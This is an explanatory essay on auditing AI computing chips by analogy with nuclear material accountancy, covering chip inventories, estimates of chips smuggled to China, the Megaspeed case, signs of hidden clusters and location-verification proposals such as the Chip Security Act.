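An auditor can check what a random sample of chips was doing only if the list of chips is right. Compute auditing comes closest to nuclear accountancy in checking this list, because an inspector can find, identify and count chips much like fuel assemblies in a store. But counting the listed chips doesn't reveal any that were left off. Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq in 1991 how much they could miss by checking only what a state had declared.

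### An inventory of chips

Staff count chips instead of measuring them, so a data centre's chip account should close at exactly zero:

chips expected = last count + received − sent away − scrapped

A site that counted 100,000 chips in January, then received 4,000, sent away 1,000 and scrapped 800 over the year should have 102,200. If inspectors find 102,150, the gap cannot be instrument error, because chips are counted rather than measured with a scale or power meter. Either an entry is wrong or 50 chips are somewhere else. Fifty H100s would need about 16 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, so the auditor may decide not to pursue them. But the auditor knows the gap is real, which inspectors at a reprocessing plant often cannot establish.

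The listing could follow Krawec's hardware inventory report, in which a data centre's operator would list its AI chips, ordinary processors, server boards, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling systems. The report would go privately to a verification body, as states' declarations go to the IAEA, because companies might cooperate more readily if competitors could not see it. She considers the idea conceptually sound, but its feasibility is rated low because no body could demand the reports. For some of the world's chips, a single government could do so. The United States already requires licences to export advanced chips, and could make a yearly listing a condition of the licence.

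Each entry would need a serial number. Inspectors would pick numbers from the list and ask to see those chips, to find any that are missing. They would also pick chips in the racks and look them up, to find any that are unlisted. Running 3,300 chips for 90 days would be enough to reach 10^25 FLOP. If that many of 100,000 listed chips were working elsewhere, inspectors would have to check about 90 for a 95 per cent chance of finding one missing. An operator willing to wait a year would have to move only about 800 chips, and inspectors would then have to check about 370. Either check would take much less work than re-running thousands of computations.

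A serial number alone does not prove a chip's identity. In written testimony to the House science committee, Allen cited reporting that smugglers had copied serial numbers onto other servers before an inspection. Recent Nvidia chips can prove their identity cryptographically, each answering a challenge with a secret key that only that chip holds. Checking this would be like testing a fuel assembly's radiation to make sure it is not a dummy. An auditor would also need seals or unannounced return visits, because some companies removed chips from servers after inspectors had left, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*.

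Scrapping is the weakest entry in the account because nobody receives a scrapped chip, so the auditor can't compare two records as with a shipment between sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years, so a site with 100,000 chips retires roughly 17,000 to 33,000 a year. An operator who falsely reported a fifth of those as dead could assemble a cluster able to reach 10^25 FLOP within 90 days, even allowing for old chips being slower. The obvious precaution is to make operators keep dead chips until an inspector has watched them being destroyed.

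### A balance for the whole supply

Site accounts cannot reveal chips that never arrived at a declared site. For those an auditor would need a balance for a whole country:

chips unaccounted for = made + imported − exported − installed at known sites − retired

For the world as a whole, imports and exports cancel. Nobody has the records to close this balance, but Epoch AI publishes estimates of several terms. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia chips by dividing the company's revenue by estimated prices. It gives totals in H100-equivalents, where a chip's value is its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit.

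The first edition of the explorer put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPUs it makes with Google, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* assigns chips to the companies that own them and puts chips without a known owner in a category called "Other", which works much like material unaccounted for (MUF). Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a correction to this category in April 2026. The analysts had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other", which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. A cluster of 33,000 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so the error was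 as large as about 30 such clusters.

The correction implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which 33,000 is less than 0.2 per cent. If the errors behaved like measurement errors, the 3.3σ rule would require a σ of about 0.05 per cent to detect that many missing chips, compared with the 1 per cent that a reprocessing plant achieves. But the error in chip estimates does not come from physical limits on measurement. Manufacturers know how many chips they have sold, and to whom. An inspector with access to their books could replace most of the estimates with counts, and Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry and chain of custody for this purpose. Chips sold before the registry opened would remain a problem until they wore out. If chips last at most six years, a registry that opened in 2027 would cover nearly all of them by 2033.

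An auditor would also have to record the chips actually shipped, not those approved for export. Official records released by a House committee chairman list 879,868 advanced chips that the US Commerce Department approved for export to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. But Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026) notes that the approvals do not prove the chips were delivered, and Nvidia has confirmed it stopped shipping one of the approved models, the H200, to China.

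### How many chips went missing

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smuggling around those rules is the best-studied leak in the supply balance. Three groups have estimated its size. The table gives their results in H100-equivalents as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists them, and converts each into clusters of 33,000 H100s:

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range | Clusters able to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days |
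|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 | 3 (0.4–18) |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | To end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 14 (6–39) |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | 20 (9–48) |

Epoch AI estimated the number from both ends of the trade. At the export end, its analysts added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They then adjusted for false allegations and for undetected smuggling, and the second adjustment causes most of the uncertainty. They assumed a detection rate of about 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion, but considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible, and that range alone changes the total by a factor of eight.

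The estimate at the Chinese end is the number of sellers multiplied by the chips each one sells, a method taken from CNAS (2025), which searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, with an implied stock of about 100,000 H100s. The median estimate was 530,000 at the export end and 700,000 at the Chinese end. The two figures are reassuringly close, although both rely on some of the same cases and press reports.

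Epoch AI's range is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide. That many chips could form about 40 clusters that could each reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, or 400 that could each reach 10^25. An audit that relied on figures this uncertain could not rule out a hidden training run.

But the government of the country where smuggled chips end up may know about them. Reselling them is legal in China, and China could include them in a declaration under an AI agreement. The estimates also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which US rules generally permit. They are better evidence of how badly outsiders count chips than of how many chips are in secret clusters.

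One case looks much like a failed material balance. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, according to press reports that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia staff catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 would be equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in 26 days. Tom's Hardware reports that American officials had also noticed that the company's imports did not match the capacity of its disclosed data centres.

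Nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted any chips. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reported that the Justice Department was leading the investigation and that Megaspeed says it follows the law. Under Epoch AI's model, it is possible that none of the missing chips went to China. Some could have been in transit or in storage when Nvidia made its catalogue. Investigators who have only totals know that 50,000 chips are missing, but they would need a list of serial numbers to know which ones to ask about.

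### What Iraq had not declared

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1972. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, mainly to check the fuel of its research reactors, some of which contained highly enriched uranium. They counted the fuel item by item, and the counts matched the records. After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to search anywhere in the country. They found a large secret programme that had tried several ways of enriching uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover.

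So Iraq had declared its reactor fuel correctly, but its declaration as a whole was far from complete. Better measurements would not have helped, because undeclared uranium appears on neither side of the balance equation and no amount of it changes MUF. A data centre could likewise pass every test of its chips, meters and sealed records while its owner trained a forbidden model in another city.

The IAEA responded by gathering evidence about everything a secret programme would need. A state that accepts the Additional Protocol also declares its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, its factories for centrifuge parts and its exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, and other buildings on a nuclear site at two hours' notice if they are already inspecting it. But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in February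 2021.

Environmental sampling gives inspectors physical evidence to check against the paperwork. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Enrichment releases these particles, and removing them all from a building is very hard. A single particle of highly enriched uranium in a plant where only reactor fuel has been declared is enough to prompt questions. It shows that the material was there but not how much, and it could have arrived on second-hand equipment.

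Analysts then evaluate the state as a whole. Krawec describes three streams of information: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including news, satellite images, trade data and tips from other governments. These streams are valuable because analysts can compare them. The agency's software searches open sources such as news, journals, company announcements and social media for keywords twice a day and ranks what it finds, and analysts confirm or discard each item. Some states also volunteer details of uranium exports and shipping routes, which analysts can compare with the importer's reports. Krawec's proposed version for AI would include shipping records for computing hardware, though she expects its coverage to be incomplete.

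### Signs of a hidden cluster

A hidden cluster needs a building, electricity, chips and staff, though it leaves no particles for inspectors to find. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server, network and cooling. The 33,000 chips that reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would draw about 46 megawatts, as much as nearly 40,000 average American homes. A government would find that hard to hide from anyone with access to the grid's records. The 800 chips that reach 10^25 FLOP in a year would need only about 1.1 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use, and newer chips would need less.

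| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | New halls, cooling equipment, substations | Chips in an existing factory or underground |
| Power use | A large, steady load with no declared purpose | Small clusters, private generators |
| Customs data | Goods that appear in only one country's records | Mislabelled goods, chips made at home |
| Location checks | Chips that are not where their owner says | Chips that are offline or lack the feature |
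| Published model weights | The type of chip used in training | Unpublished models, and where the chips were |
| Insiders | Almost anything | Projects with few, loyal staff |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements. Satellite images are good for finding buildings but don't show how many chips are inside. The limits are clearest for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes the Chinese figures in its charts of the world's AI clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the infrastructure is opaque.

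Customs records come closest to accountancy, because two countries record the same shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls this pattern consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. The gap is a shipper/receiver difference on a national scale, but it is measured in dollars, and "servers" is a broad category. The research group C4ADS (2026) searched only for documents that name restricted Nvidia chips and found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, which it says almost certainly understates the true volume. The two results differ by a factor of more than 200, mainly because the first method counts the whole discrepancy and the second counts only shipments whose documents name the chips.

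The nearest thing to a cotton swipe may be the model itself. Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that the researcher Will DePue examined weights published by Chinese companies and found signs that several leading models had trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars companies from exporting to China. Like a uranium particle, this evidence points to an undeclared process but doesn't show how much of it took place. The chips could also have been in a data centre outside China, where Chinese firms often rent them. The method cannot work on a model that its developer keeps secret, which is the case an inspector would worry about most.

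A hidden cluster of any size needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, so Baker and colleagues rely on whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence to find what instruments miss. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about the cluster and how loyal they are. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected for illegal chip exports, but it still needed House approval (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*).

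Several weak sources can be strong in combination. If four sources each had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a hidden cluster, there would be a 76 per cent chance that at least one exposed it. A government hiding a cluster would try to defeat all four together, so the real figure would be lower.

### Location checks in late 2026

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a challenge to the chip, which signs its reply with its secret key. If the reply takes t seconds, then

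distance ≤ 300,000 km per second × t / 2

If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, which rules out mainland China. A slow answer doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because network congestion also causes delay. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

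Critics doubt that location checks would work at scale. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that smugglers could route the signals through other computers or disable them, and that a record of every chip's location would itself be a target for hackers. The routing objection is weak against a delay-based check, since a detour can only lengthen the delay, provided that the secret key stays inside the chip. The objection about disabling is stronger, because a chip that doesn't answer may be in a smuggler's warehouse or on a repair bench. If 1 per cent of 5 million exported chips failed to answer on a given day, officials would have 50,000 cases to explain. Hoefer also points out that officials couldn't tell from a chip's location in Singapore whether it was serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

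Location tracking for AI chips is already in limited use. Google tracks the chips in its own data centres, according to two sources who spoke to Reuters. In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the company confirmed that it can show which country a chip is in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

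No American law yet requires such checks. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would do so for advanced chips that companies export. Its progress has been slow:

- The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.
- By November the Senate had put it into its version of the yearly defence bill, along with two other measures on chip exports, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports.
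- On 3 December Congress was still considering it. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of an advocacy group who put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 per cent.

The bill would require location verification within 180 days and then a study of further security features, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Companies could comply by using signals, by having their facilities inspected, or by attesting to where their chips are, though an attestation is only another declaration. Infobae reports that a September study by a Georgetown University research centre found signals to be the cheapest option.

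The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

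The bill would help officials find diverted chips but not switch them off. Foster plans to propose next year that advanced chips should need a licence to run. The bill would also leave out most of the world's AI chips, because it covers only American exports and not chips in American data centres or from Chinese factories. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, some of it in Chinese-made chips. Each government would want the other's chips included before relying on the count.
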